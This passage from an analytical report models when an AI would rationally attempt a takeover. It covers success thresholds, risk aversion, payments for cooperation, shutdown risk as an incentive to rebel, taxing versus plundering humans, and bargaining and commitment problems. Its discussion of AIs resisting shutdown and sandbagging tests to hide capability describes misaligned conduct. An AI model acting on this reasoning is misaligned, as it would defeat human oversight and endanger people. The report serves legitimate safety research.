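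Speed could matter even if no single clash were very decisive. In the example of the two landowners, a lead of 10% with *m* equal to 1.5 grows to more than 200 to 1 after ten rounds. Armies might take decades to fight ten rounds, but an AI that could seize computing power and use it within hours might finish them before its opponents had organised a response. With *m* below 1, however, more rounds would bring the two sides closer together.

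Refuges have the opposite effect, because they would leave the loser with something that a rival with only a small lead could not capture. Examples include offline backups, factories with manual controls, many different computer systems, and forms of wealth that are hard to seize, such as skills that people can refuse to use.

The total amount that both sides invest could also shift the advantage. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used contest success functions to model ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both cases, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. For software, the intuition is that an attacker who starts searching finds flaws that nobody has fixed, but a program has a limited number of them, and defenders who search hard enough will eventually find most. If AI makes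 searching easy for everyone, people might therefore be in most danger before their own searches have caught up.

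## When an attempt can fail

When two sides fight over steel, each may end up with some of it, but a coup more often leaves one side in charge and the other in prison, and neither knows beforehand which side will win. Gans's AI never faces this kind of risk, because it always reaches the level of power it spends resources to reach. Suppose instead that an AI must choose between a safe alternative and a bid for control that might fail, and that people will switch the AI off if the bid fails.

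### The chance of success an agent needs

Let *p* be the probability of success. Write *S* for the AI's payoff if it succeeds, *L* for its payoff if it fails and *R* for its payoff if it holds back. On average, an attempt yields *pS* + (1 − *p*)*L*, which is more than *R* when

*p* > (*R* − *L*)/(*S* − *L*).

Suppose the AI would have 0.25 units of resources if it made no attempt, 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The chance of success it needs for an attempt to be worthwhile depends on how it values resources.

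| Payoff from *N* units | Holding back | Success | Failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N*² | 0.0625 | 1 | 0 | more than 6.25% |
| *N* | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | more than 25% |
| √*N* | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | more than 50% |

When the AI was certain of the result, these three payoffs all led it to choose the same level of power, because only the ranking of outcomes mattered. When the attempt can fail, it also matters how much better one outcome is than another. With the square-root payoff, success would add 0.5 and failure would take away 0.5, so the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50%. With the linear payoff, success would add 0.75 and failure would take away 0.25, so any chance above 25% is enough.

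Economists call an agent with the square-root payoff risk-averse, one with the linear payoff risk-neutral and one with the squared payoff risk-seeking. Punishment for failure raises the chance of success that each of them needs to justify an attempt. If failure lowered the risk-neutral AI's payoff by a further 0.25, perhaps because people destroyed paperclips it had already made, it would need a chance of success above 40%.

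An AI that can choose its level of power can also choose how much risk to run. Take the case with equal holdings and *k* = 0.8, where maximal power was the best choice and left the AI with 0.6 units. Now let the chance of failure rise in proportion to the power it seeks, reaching *h* at the top, and let failure leave it with nothing. A risk-neutral AI maximises

(1 − *hy*)(*y* − 0.4*y*²),

and still goes to the top as long as *h* is no more than 25%. An AI with the square-root payoff does so only if *h* is no more than about 14%. If *h* is 40%, the first stops at a power level of 0.83 and the second at 0.625.

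### Carlsmith's conditions

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed the conditions that must hold before an AI would rationally try to take over the world. He refined the list in a later essay and sorted the conditions into three groups.

The first group concerns agency. The AI must be able to make and compare plans, its behaviour must follow from this planning, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must also think of taking over as an option. The second group concerns motivation. The AI must care about some outcome in the world over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to acquire more computers, however useful they would be.

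Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet these conditions, or come close, because a good automated employee would need most of the same abilities. He is less sure about the third group, the incentives. Here the AI compares its best plan for seizing power with its best alternative, and the result depends on its chance of success and on four attitudes: satisfaction (how much it likes the alternative), ambition (how much it values the power it would gain), inhibition (how much it dislikes what it would have to do to seize power), and failure aversion (how much it dislikes trying and failing).

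Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false identity. Suppose she scores that life at 100, getting caught at 0 and keeping her job at 60. The hack is worth trying only if its chance of success is at least 60%, so she stays honest. If her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the score of success by 20 points, the chance must be at least 75%. If she has no such scruples and scores her job at only 30, a 30% chance is enough, and she goes ahead.

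Carlsmith finds the classic case for expecting an AI takeover in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and in the work of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that this case depends heavily on the premise that some AIs will be able to take over very easily and by many different routes. An AI that is almost sure to succeed can ignore the consequences of failure, and with many routes available, it can probably find one that involves nothing it objects to doing. A slight preference for being in charge is then enough to motivate a takeover.

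If success is less certain, a slight preference for having power is not enough to make seeking it worthwhile. Bostrom describes an AI that keeps recounting its paperclips. Suppose it wanted only one paperclip and was already 99.9% sure it had made it. If a failed takeover meant losing the paperclip, the AI would need a chance of success above 99.9% to gain anything by trying, even if ruling the world would make it 100% sure.

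The value of success also depends on which kind of takeover is possible. Someone might gladly accept a peaceful kingdom but have no use for one they could conquer only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Similarly, an AI that needed help from AIs with different goals would probably have to share the gains with them.

In a comment on Carlsmith's post, Matthew Barnett argued that other AIs, like humans, would have reason to resist a takeover, and that someone might discover the plot early. Erich Grunewald replied that Neanderthals could also fight back, yet humans still played a large part in their extinction. Barnett accepted that a less capable population sometimes dies out this way, but not that this is the normal result.

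None of this offers much protection from an AI that could win easily. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would be in that position if progress were very fast. If other powerful AIs could keep it in check, people would still depend on those AIs not to join it or rebel separately.

### Making AI systems risk-averse

A risk-averse agent needs a better chance of success before it will act, so some researchers want to make AI systems risk-averse on purpose. Carl Shulman was already discussing risk aversion in AIs that are unsure of winning a conflict in 2011. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to value wealth of *w* dollars at roughly

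*u*(*w*) = 1 − e<sup>−0.01*w*</sup>.

This payoff can never exceed 1, and $1,000 already brings it to 0.99995, so owning the universe is worth hardly any more.

Suppose such an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would have nothing if it failed. People offer to pay it *x* dollars to cooperate, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will keep their word. Rebellion is worth at most 0.5 to it. Cooperation is worth 0.51(1 − e<sup>−0.01*x*</sup>), which is more than 0.5 if the offer is about $394. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, that is equivalent to around 10 cents a day. If it were certain that people would pay, a single payment of $70 would be enough. A risk-neutral AI that thought there was a 51% chance of being paid would have to be offered 98% of the universe.

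No payment is large enough to deter an AI that thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this may be true of extremely powerful AIs. They hope that people will first be able to pay less powerful ones to reveal their real goals and help with safety research. And an AI that turns down a risky attempt today may be waiting for a better chance.

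An AI can also be too risk-averse. An extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. A risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might refuse a very beneficial task because of a tiny risk of a terrible future. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximising welfare.

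An intelligent AI might not give up a preference for a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of everything. Thornley and MacAskill say the preference looks unwise but is consistent, so nobody could exploit the AI by leading it through a series of trades that left it worse off by its own standard.

The hardest part may be the training, because developers can offer AIs only small gambles but need them to be cautious about enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it hypothetical prizes far larger than the world economy. It chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after the most successful training, which is still far too unreliable for a safeguard.

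In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead gave four models a written description of a risk-averse character and trained them to behave that way even without the description. They then changed the format of the test, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". On these tests, the best character-trained versions of two models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on sample gambles. For the other two models, training on sample gambles worked at least as well, and one character-trained model became too cautious to take clearly worthwhile bets. Character training also increased all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

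### Making AI systems easy to satisfy

Redwood Research proposes satisfying the AI preferences that are cheap to satisfy, which also gives the AI something to lose if a takeover attempt fails. Alex Mallen, who wrote the proposal, works out when this should prevent an attempt. Suppose cooperation gives the AI 99% of the best result it could hope for, and it is 90% sure that the developers will keep their promise. An attempt is then worthwhile for the AI only if its chance of success is above 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%.

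This calculation fails if the AI secretly has other wants that take more resources to satisfy, or if it overestimates its chances of success. An AI that already has nearly everything it wants might also put less effort into its work, though Mallen thinks a little further training could correct this. Developers also have to find out what the AI wants. When Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice of rewards, the model generally denied having any preferences of its own.

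The possibility of failure also weakens the objection, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one insatiable preference is enough. The AI in the earlier example got a payoff of 0.3 from moderate power and only 0.003 more from maximal power. If a failed attempt to reach the top would leave it with nothing, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99%. The objection is strongest for an AI that can take everything at almost no risk, which is also the case Carlsmith thinks the classic argument depends on.

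### When holding back is risky too

People may shut down an AI that has done nothing wrong, because they distrust it or have built a better one. This report has so far left out that risk by treating the alternative to seizing power as safe. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, which Denis Saklakov published in January 2026, includes it.

In Saklakov's model, time passes in steps, and the AI earns one unit of reward in each step while it is running. It multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor, γ, for every step it has to wait. If it holds back, people shut it down with probability *q* in each step. It therefore has a 1 − *q* chance of surviving each step, and its expected reward is

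1 + γ(1 − *q*) + γ²(1 − *q*)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − *q*)).

If the AI seizes control, it pays a cost *C* and earns nothing in that step, but afterwards it earns one unit per step for ever. That is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … − *C*, or γ/(1 − γ) − *C*. The incentive to seize control, Δ, is the difference between the two:

Δ = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *q*)) − *C*.

With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, permanent control is worth 99 steps' reward, before subtracting any reward lost in seizing it, and holding back is worth about 50.3. Seizing control is therefore better if it loses less than about 48.7 steps' reward.

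Saklakov assumes that an attempt always succeeds. If it succeeds only with probability *p*, and failure means immediate shutdown, the first term becomes *p*γ/(1 − γ). Even if the AI gives up no reward to make the attempt, 99*p* must be more than 50.3, so the AI needs about a 51% chance of success. If it gives up 10 steps' reward whether or not the attempt succeeds, it needs about 61%. In the next table, γ stays at 0.99 and the risk of shutdown varies.

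| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of holding back | Highest cost worth paying for certain control | Chance of success needed if the attempt costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | none | never worthwhile |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 | 92% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 48.7 | 51% |
| 5% | 16.8 | 82.2 | 17% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 | 9% |

In this model, more frequent shutdowns make the AI more willing to rebel, because only a cooperating AI faces them. If it expects people to switch it off soon anyway, it has little to lose by rebelling. Punishing only failed attempts makes the AI less willing to rebel, since it can avoid the punishment by cooperating.

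Nuclear deterrence depends on the same distinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a country that could strike first. If *V* is the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation, *I* the cost of the strike and *p* the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons in time, a first strike pays only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*.

With *p* = 0.5, *I* = 1 and *D* = 10, victory must be worth more than 12 to justify a first strike. Doubling *D*, the damage from retaliation, raises that to 22, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. But these thresholds apply only if a country that waits is safe. If waiting carried an expected loss of 5 because the enemy might strike first, victory would need to be worth only more than 2 with *D* = 10.

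The chance of success an AI needs also depends on its patience. With a 1% chance of shutdown, an AI with γ = 0.999 needs a 9% chance of success if the attempt requires no sacrifice. One with γ = 0.9 would not try even if success were certain. A stronger preference for immediate rewards, like the one Dhoot and colleagues found after their training, could therefore make an AI less inclined to seize power.

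Saklakov also argues that an AI should act at once or not at all, since waiting only exposes it to more risk of shutdown. That follows if success is certain and the cost never changes. But an AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step might have a 60% chance of success now and a 90% chance in ten steps. Acting now is then worth about 59, while waiting ten steps to act is worth about 82, even after accounting for the risk of shutdown in the meantime.

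### Whether peace can last

Saklakov then lets people respond by either trusting the AI or trying to shut it down first, while the AI can cooperate or fight. He concludes that peace cannot be stable if Δ is zero or more. An AI with something to gain would fight people who trusted it, so people who understand this would try to shut it down first.

The argument has a gap, because the chance of shutdown in Δ stays the same even when people choose to trust the AI. In the main example, Δ is positive only because people shut down a cooperative AI 1% of the time. If people who trusted the AI never shut it down, holding back would be worth 100 and control at most 99. The AI would then cooperate, and people who expected this would have no reason to strike. This would be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by changing only its own choice.

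People would have to trust the AI almost completely, however. If taking control were certain to succeed and lost the AI no reward, it would stay peaceful only if the chance of shutdown were below about 1 in 10,000 per step. If the AI had to give up 10 steps' reward to take control, the limit would be about 1 in 800. People could keep an off switch for AIs that start to fight, but they would have to almost never use it on a cooperative one by mistake. They might not be able to promise this believably, and keeping the promise would be dangerous if they could not tell a cooperative AI from one that was waiting to take control.

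Even if the chance of shutdown is fixed, Saklakov's conclusion is too strong. When Δ is zero, the AI gains nothing by fighting, so peace remains an equilibrium, though a fragile one. When Δ is positive, peace is not an equilibrium, but open conflict may not be one either. That depends on the AI's payoff from fighting people who are already trying to shut it down, which Saklakov describes only as low. If that payoff is worse than being off, the AI would rather give in. But people who expected it to give in would do better to trust it, and then it would do better to fight. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so each side would have to make its choice unpredictable.

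The possibility of failure makes peace easier to achieve. With a 1% chance of shutdown per step and a 40% chance of success, an attempt is worth at most 39.6 and holding back is worth 50.3. Δ is therefore negative, and peace is an equilibrium even by Saklakov's reasoning. Better security would make peace more stable by lowering the chance of success. But if people became nervous and raised the chance of shutdown to 5% per step, holding back would be worth only 16.8, and the same AI would have good reason to make an attempt.

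## Seizing, taxing or trading

An agent that could profit from power may have something better to do. Gans's AI has no other way to get resources, but a real system could sell its services. Suppose its best lawful plan would bring in *R* units of resources over time, and that nobody would trade with it if it also robbed people. Maximal power is then worth seeking only if

*F*(1) − *c*(1) ≥ *R*.

In the case with equal holdings and *k* = 0.8, maximal power left the AI with 0.6 units. If it could earn 0.7 units by trading, it would leave other people's property alone.

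### The argument that trade beats conquest

Matthew Barnett, who argued that other AIs would resist a takeover, also doubts that an AI able to take over would usually want to. It could fight for everyone's property, or it could compromise, obey the law and grow rich enough to buy what it wants. Fighting uses up resources and might end in defeat. If humans are weak, the AI could defeat them more easily but would gain less by doing so, because they would pose little threat. Barnett expects many competing AIs to inherit today's laws and keep using them, which would also protect human property.

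Political scientists have a standard model of the first part of this argument, and *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026), applies it to AI systems with roughly human abilities. Two sides dispute one unit of resources. War destroys a fraction *d* of it, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI wins with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humans. These add up to only 1 − *d*, so some peaceful division always gives both sides more than they would expect from fighting.

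| AI's chance of victory | Fraction war destroys | Value of war to the AI | Value of war to humans | Shares for humans that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| 99% | 20% | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

War wastes resources in every row, as Barnett says, but in the last row people who avoid a war keep at most 2% of what is in dispute. The terms of a peaceful settlement depend on the balance of power, so it protects people only while they are strong enough that the AI would lose a lot in a war, or useful enough that it would lose something without them. An AI that planned to use the resources of other planets might also think the damage from a war on Earth hardly mattered.

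The table also shows that the AI can benefit from power without fighting. If it raises its chance of victory from 50% to 90%, the smallest share it would accept in a settlement rises from 0.40 to 0.72. The losses from war are a good reason not to start one, but the AI still has a reason to become stronger.

### Punishment and escape

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson asks how an already powerful AI that does not care about people would treat them. In his example, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson first assumes that people can still punish theft, then removes their advantages one at a time.

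The AI first chooses whether to buy zinc or steal it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. The AI most prefers stealing without punishment and least prefers stealing with punishment, so it buys zinc if it expects to be punished. People punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than by letting it pass. If they would lose 6 tonnes of zinc by punishing, they will punish a theft that does 10 tonnes' worth of harm but not one that does 3. The threat of punishment stops large thefts, but if people decide each case separately, the AI could still take a great deal through many small thefts.

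Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move their mines and factories to a rival's territory. An AI that takes everything this year will find fewer people to rob next year, so it may prefer to "skim", taking little enough that they stay. The threat of leaving restrains the AI only if, after a theft, people would lose less to a rival than they would by staying. Thompson suggests that a rival might have less use for zinc or be more benevolent. If the rivals agree to take everything, people have nowhere better to go.

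### When a ruler prefers taxes

In Thompson's third case, one AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. The AI can still end up with less by taking too much, because people who expect to lose everything have no reason to produce more than they need to survive. The economist Mancur Olson said that a ruler in this position has an "encompassing interest" in its subjects' output, since it can take more when they produce more.

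Suppose that stealing everything brings in *S* in the first year and only *s* in each later year, while a moderate tax brings in *T* every year. Let δ be the AI's yearly discount factor, which is higher the more patient it is. Taxing for ever is worth

*T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − δ),

and stealing is worth

*S* + δ*s* + δ²*s* + … = *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Taxing is at least as good if *T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ(*S* − *s*), which is the same as

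δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

The numerator is what the AI gives up this year by taxing, and the denominator is how much its takings fall after a theft. With *S* = 10, *T* = 4 and *s* = 1, the AI taxes if δ is at least 6/9, or about 0.67.

| Discount factor (δ) | Value of taxing | Value of stealing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.67 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 109 |

The tax that raises the most for the AI may still be very heavy. Suppose people would produce 16 tonnes a year without a tax, and 16(1 − *t*) tonnes if the AI took a fraction *t* of their output. The AI's revenue, 16*t*(1 − *t*), is highest when *t* is one half. People then produce 8 tonnes and keep 4, a quarter of what they would have had without the tax. If they also have 2 tonnes stored, a thief could take 10 tonnes in the first year, as in the example.

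Thompson accepts that slavery fits the same reasoning. An owner who wants the most output over many years would feed, educate and treat slaves well enough to keep them productive. So Thompson's conclusion that people would avoid catastrophe means only that the AI would not take everything.

### How patient would an AI be?

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But a long life won't keep it from stealing unless it also expects to stay in charge. If δ would otherwise be 0.9 and a rival has a 30% chance of overthrowing the AI each year, the AI should value next year's takings at only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 of this year's. This is below 0.67, so the AI would steal.

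Fast growth has the same effect. If the AI can invest what it takes and increase it by a fraction *g* every year, a tonne next year is worth only 1/(1 + *g*) of a tonne now, however patient the AI is. At 50% growth, this is 0.67, and taxing and stealing are equally good. An AI that could double its resources every year would do better to take everything at once and invest it. Thompson's calculation leaves out this possibility, which matters most for an AI that expands as fast as Bostrom's paperclip maker.

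Because impatience makes power less worth seeking, some researchers hope to train AIs to care only about the near future. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI that became powerful anyway would be more likely to plunder.

### Maximal power without maximal taking

Gans's AI takes everything once it becomes the most powerful agent. Thompson's ruler could do the same but may choose not to. How much power to acquire and how much to take with it are therefore separate choices, and it can be optimal to maximize one but not the other.

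Taxing people after a takeover leaves them better off than plundering them, but the option to tax also gives an AI a stronger reason to attempt the takeover. With δ = 0.9, ruling is worth 40 tonnes to an AI that can tax and 19 to one that can only plunder. If becoming the ruler used up 30 tonnes, only the AI that could tax would do it.

Lawful trade could still be better. At the same discount factor, earning 3 tonnes a year by trading would be worth 30 tonnes to the AI, so it would seek power only if gaining it used up less than 10 tonnes. Earning 5 tonnes a year would be worth 50, and the AI would not want to rule even if gaining power used up nothing. This is possible because people who pay no tax produce twice as much. Thompson rules out trade being better by assuming that it brings the AI less each year than theft does, even after production has collapsed. Under that assumption, an AI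 that can't be punished and has a long-term stake never trades.

### Goods that do not exist yet

The AI trades again in Thompson's last and harshest case, where it gets only one chance to take from people and so has no interest in their future output. If people produce a surplus, the AI steals it, so they produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. The AI can get more zinc only by paying people in advance to make it. They deliver the zinc because otherwise the AI would take what little they have.

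The AI pays if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much as whatever else it could do with its time. If the zinc is worth 6 on delivery and the alternative is worth 3 now, the AI pays as long as it values a gain on delivery at least half as much as the same gain now. Thompson borrowed the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's study of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

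In this case, the AI can only steal, trade or leave people alone. It can't force them to work, although Thompson discusses slavery elsewhere in the paper. It has no use for the land they live on. If it wanted the land, a population that produced nothing would be an obstacle.

### What people can bargain for

Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than Thompson because he applies a stricter standard. He asks whether people would be at least as well off as they were before AI existed, whereas Thompson asks whether the AI would take everything. A bargain doesn't guarantee that people would be as well off as before, because each side will accept any deal that is better for it than no deal, and without a deal people might lose much of what they used to have.

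In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. People receive a share *x*, and the AI uses the rest for its own goal. Three other numbers matter:

- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help.
- γ is the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce.
- *x*<sub>h</sub> is the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI.

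Let κ be what a fully productive AI makes from one unit of resources. With a deal that keeps people working, it makes κ(1 − *x*). Without a deal, it has all the resources but is less productive and suffers the damage, so it makes κ(θ − γ). An AI that doesn't care about people accepts the deal only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ − γ, which means that *x* must be less than 1 − θ + γ. Since people need more than *x*<sub>h</sub>, a deal that leaves them better off than before is possible only if

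*x*<sub>h</sub> < 1 − θ + γ.

Here 1 − θ is the AI's dependence on people. The leverage people get from this dependence and their ability to do damage must together exceed the share they need.

In Mohseni's main example, AI has made resources three times as productive in human hands, so people need only a third of them to be as well off as before. Suppose people can do damage worth 5% of the AI's output. If the AI is 60% independent, it will give up as much as 45% of resources, so people can end up better off. If it is 80% independent, it will give up at most 25%, which is less than the third they need.

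The AI's capability, κ, cancels out of the condition. A more capable AI gains more from human help, but it also makes more without it. Capability still matters indirectly, because a more capable AI will probably need less help and would lose a smaller share of its output to any given amount of damage. If people can destroy 0.4 units of output, that is 40% of what an AI can make if κ = 1, but only 4% if κ = 10.

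People can get a bad deal even when the condition is met, because an AI that bargains hard can keep nearly all the gains. If a breakdown would leave people with half of what they had before AI, an AI with all the bargaining power needs to offer them only that half, provided it is enough to keep them working. This is true even if the AI depends on them completely. Mohseni traces one hypothetical path on which the AI's independence and bargaining power grow together. On that path, people fall below what they had before AI when the AI is about 34% independent, although the condition is met up to 67%.

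People may also undercut one another. Mohseni shows that if several groups can supply the same thing, competition drives down what the AI pays each group until the group is no better off than it would be without a deal. Only a group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips, can hold out for more, and that group might prosper while everyone else becomes poorer.

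### How much would the AI have to care?

When an AI no longer needs people or fears them, exchange cannot keep them above their old standard. The AI must value their welfare for its own sake. Mohseni gives human welfare a weight α in the AI's payoff and the AI's own goal a weight 1 − α. Leaving people slightly more resources costs the AI (1 − α)κ per unit. It gains α*u*′, where *u*′ is the benefit to people of an extra unit when they have exactly the share they need. A fully independent AI with all the bargaining power leaves them more than that share only if

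α > κ/(κ + *u*′).

In the main example, *u*′ is about 1.1. The required weight is 0.48 when κ is 1, 0.90 when it is 10 and 0.99 when it is 100. These figures depend on the units for the two payoffs, but for any fixed units the weight approaches 1 as κ grows.

This result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, that an extra unit of resources becomes more and more valuable to the AI compared with its value to people. The required weight stays bounded if the AI's goal can be satisfied, or if resources become more productive for people as fast as they do for the AI. When both productivities equal κ, the weight is about 0.73 at every level of κ. Mohseni doubts that the gains for people could keep pace indefinitely, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

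Insatiable goals also make the AI more likely to want what people have. If it could get everything it wanted elsewhere, it might leave them alone, and they would lose nothing. Barnett similarly argues that an AI that doesn't need people has less reason to harm them. But the condition for a good bargain doesn't depend on insatiable goals growing more valuable with capability. In the model, even an AI with modest ambitions loses something whenever it leaves resources to people who do nothing for it.

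An AI that cares about people may also lose ground to AIs that don't. Suppose a caring AI leaves people a third of its resources, an uncaring one keeps everything, and both grow in proportion to what they keep. Uncaring AIs then spread unless their expected penalty is at least a third of their resources. If the penalty is losing half their resources, inspectors must catch them at least two thirds of the time to prevent this.

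### Where the two models part

The most important difference between Thompson and Mohseni is whether people go on producing something the AI needs. In Thompson's example, takings fall from 10 tonnes to 1 after a theft because people stop working and nobody replaces them. If the AI could run the seized mines itself and get 5 tonnes a year, it would be more independent in Mohseni's terms, and *s* would be greater than *T*. Stealing would then bring in more than taxing in the first year and in every later one, so no amount of patience would make the AI choose taxes.

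Thompson argues that comparative advantage would keep people useful to an AI. Even if the AI were better than people at mining, it might gain more by leaving the mining to them and spending its limited computing power on designing spacecraft. Mohseni agrees that this would make the AI somewhat dependent on people, but says that what they add must also be worth more than the resources they need. The economics writer Noah Smith also expects comparative advantage to protect human jobs, but makes an exception if the AI could turn energy into more computing power. The AI might then do better to starve people and use the energy they would have consumed to expand its computing power.

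The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Horses could still do some work, but they also needed land and food. If AI can replace human labour in the same way, the encompassing interest disappears, and Thompson's model predicts seizure as readily as Mohseni's does. If people stay useful, both models allow a peaceful outcome in which people are poorer than before. The workers who keep 4 tonnes out of a possible 16 have avoided what Thompson counts as a catastrophe, but probably not what Mohseni does.

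### Promises from a growing power

Even when both sides would gain from a deal today, they may not trust each other to keep it. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell used this commitment problem to explain why rational countries sometimes go to war. If one side is getting stronger, it can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is able to demand better ones. Its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

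Goldstein applies this to people and AI with a two-round model. Suppose each round has one unit of resources to divide, and a war in the first round destroys 20% of both units and gives the winner the rest. People have a 70% chance of winning now, but only a 10% chance if they wait until the second round. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12 units to them.

If the AI could promise people 0.6 units in each round, both sides would prefer that deal to war. People would get 1.2 in total and the AI would get 0.8, whereas war would give it only 0.48 on average. But in the second round, war would be worth just 0.08 to people, so the AI could cut their share to little more than that. Even if it gave them everything in the first round, they would expect only about 1.08 in total, which is less than they would expect from attacking at the start. So they attack, or the AI expects this and attacks first.

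Goldstein thinks this problem would be unusually severe with AI, because its abilities may improve quickly and in sudden jumps. Fearon argued that countries can often handle a gradual change in power by adjusting the terms of their bargain as they go. Sudden changes leave no time for that. Some compromises would themselves shift the balance of power, since an AI would become weaker by accepting an off switch and stronger by winning a right to improve itself. Goldstein's proposals include limits on how far AI capabilities can increase. Rival states could face a similar problem before any AI is powerful enough to fight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a state might attack to stop another from building a superintelligence first.

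Wars can also start because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, people think they have a 60% chance, and both expect war to destroy 20% of the resources. The AI then wants at least 56% of the resources and people want at least 48%, which adds up to more than 100%, so no division satisfies both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has experience of such a war.

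People might stop AI development instead of starting a war. In Mohseni's model, they do so whenever they expect the next agreement to be worse for them than the present one, even if continuing could have benefited both sides. A binding promise would solve this, but it would have to bind an AI that may later outwit whoever enforces it. Mohseni therefore recommends arranging such promises while people can still halt the process. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such AIs also have a reason to hide their ability. As long as they lose little by hiding it and are not too common, every capable AI, even one that cares about people, does better by performing badly on tests, so the tests don't reveal which AIs are highly capable.

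### Legal rights as a reason to cooperate

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue over basic wrongs, as companies can. Under current law, an AI's owner can delete it at will and keep everything it earns, so threats of punishment give the AI little further reason to cooperate. These rights would let it gain by cooperating.

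The argument starts from a game in which people and an AI can each attack or ignore the other. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

A contract not to fight would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. A right not to be deleted would be fragile, because a small change in the model's assumptions can stop it from working. For it to work, people must give an AI that obeys them more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 themselves, which they can do with a total of 5,000 but not with 3,999.

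Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce, and each one creates new value. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 from an attack. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting here and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only for a very patient agent. With a discount factor of δ per trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.99, the series is worth just 300. More frequent trade would raise its value, since an AI that discounted the future by 1% a year and made a thousand such trades a year would value them at nearly 300,000.

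Peace is still not certain, because rights make it only one stable outcome of the game. A side that expects an attack does better to attack too, since it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. The two sides must therefore trust each other enough to reach peace. They must also not know which trade will be their last, or they would have reason to attack just before it.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two groups had similar abilities, and neither could replace the other's work with machines.

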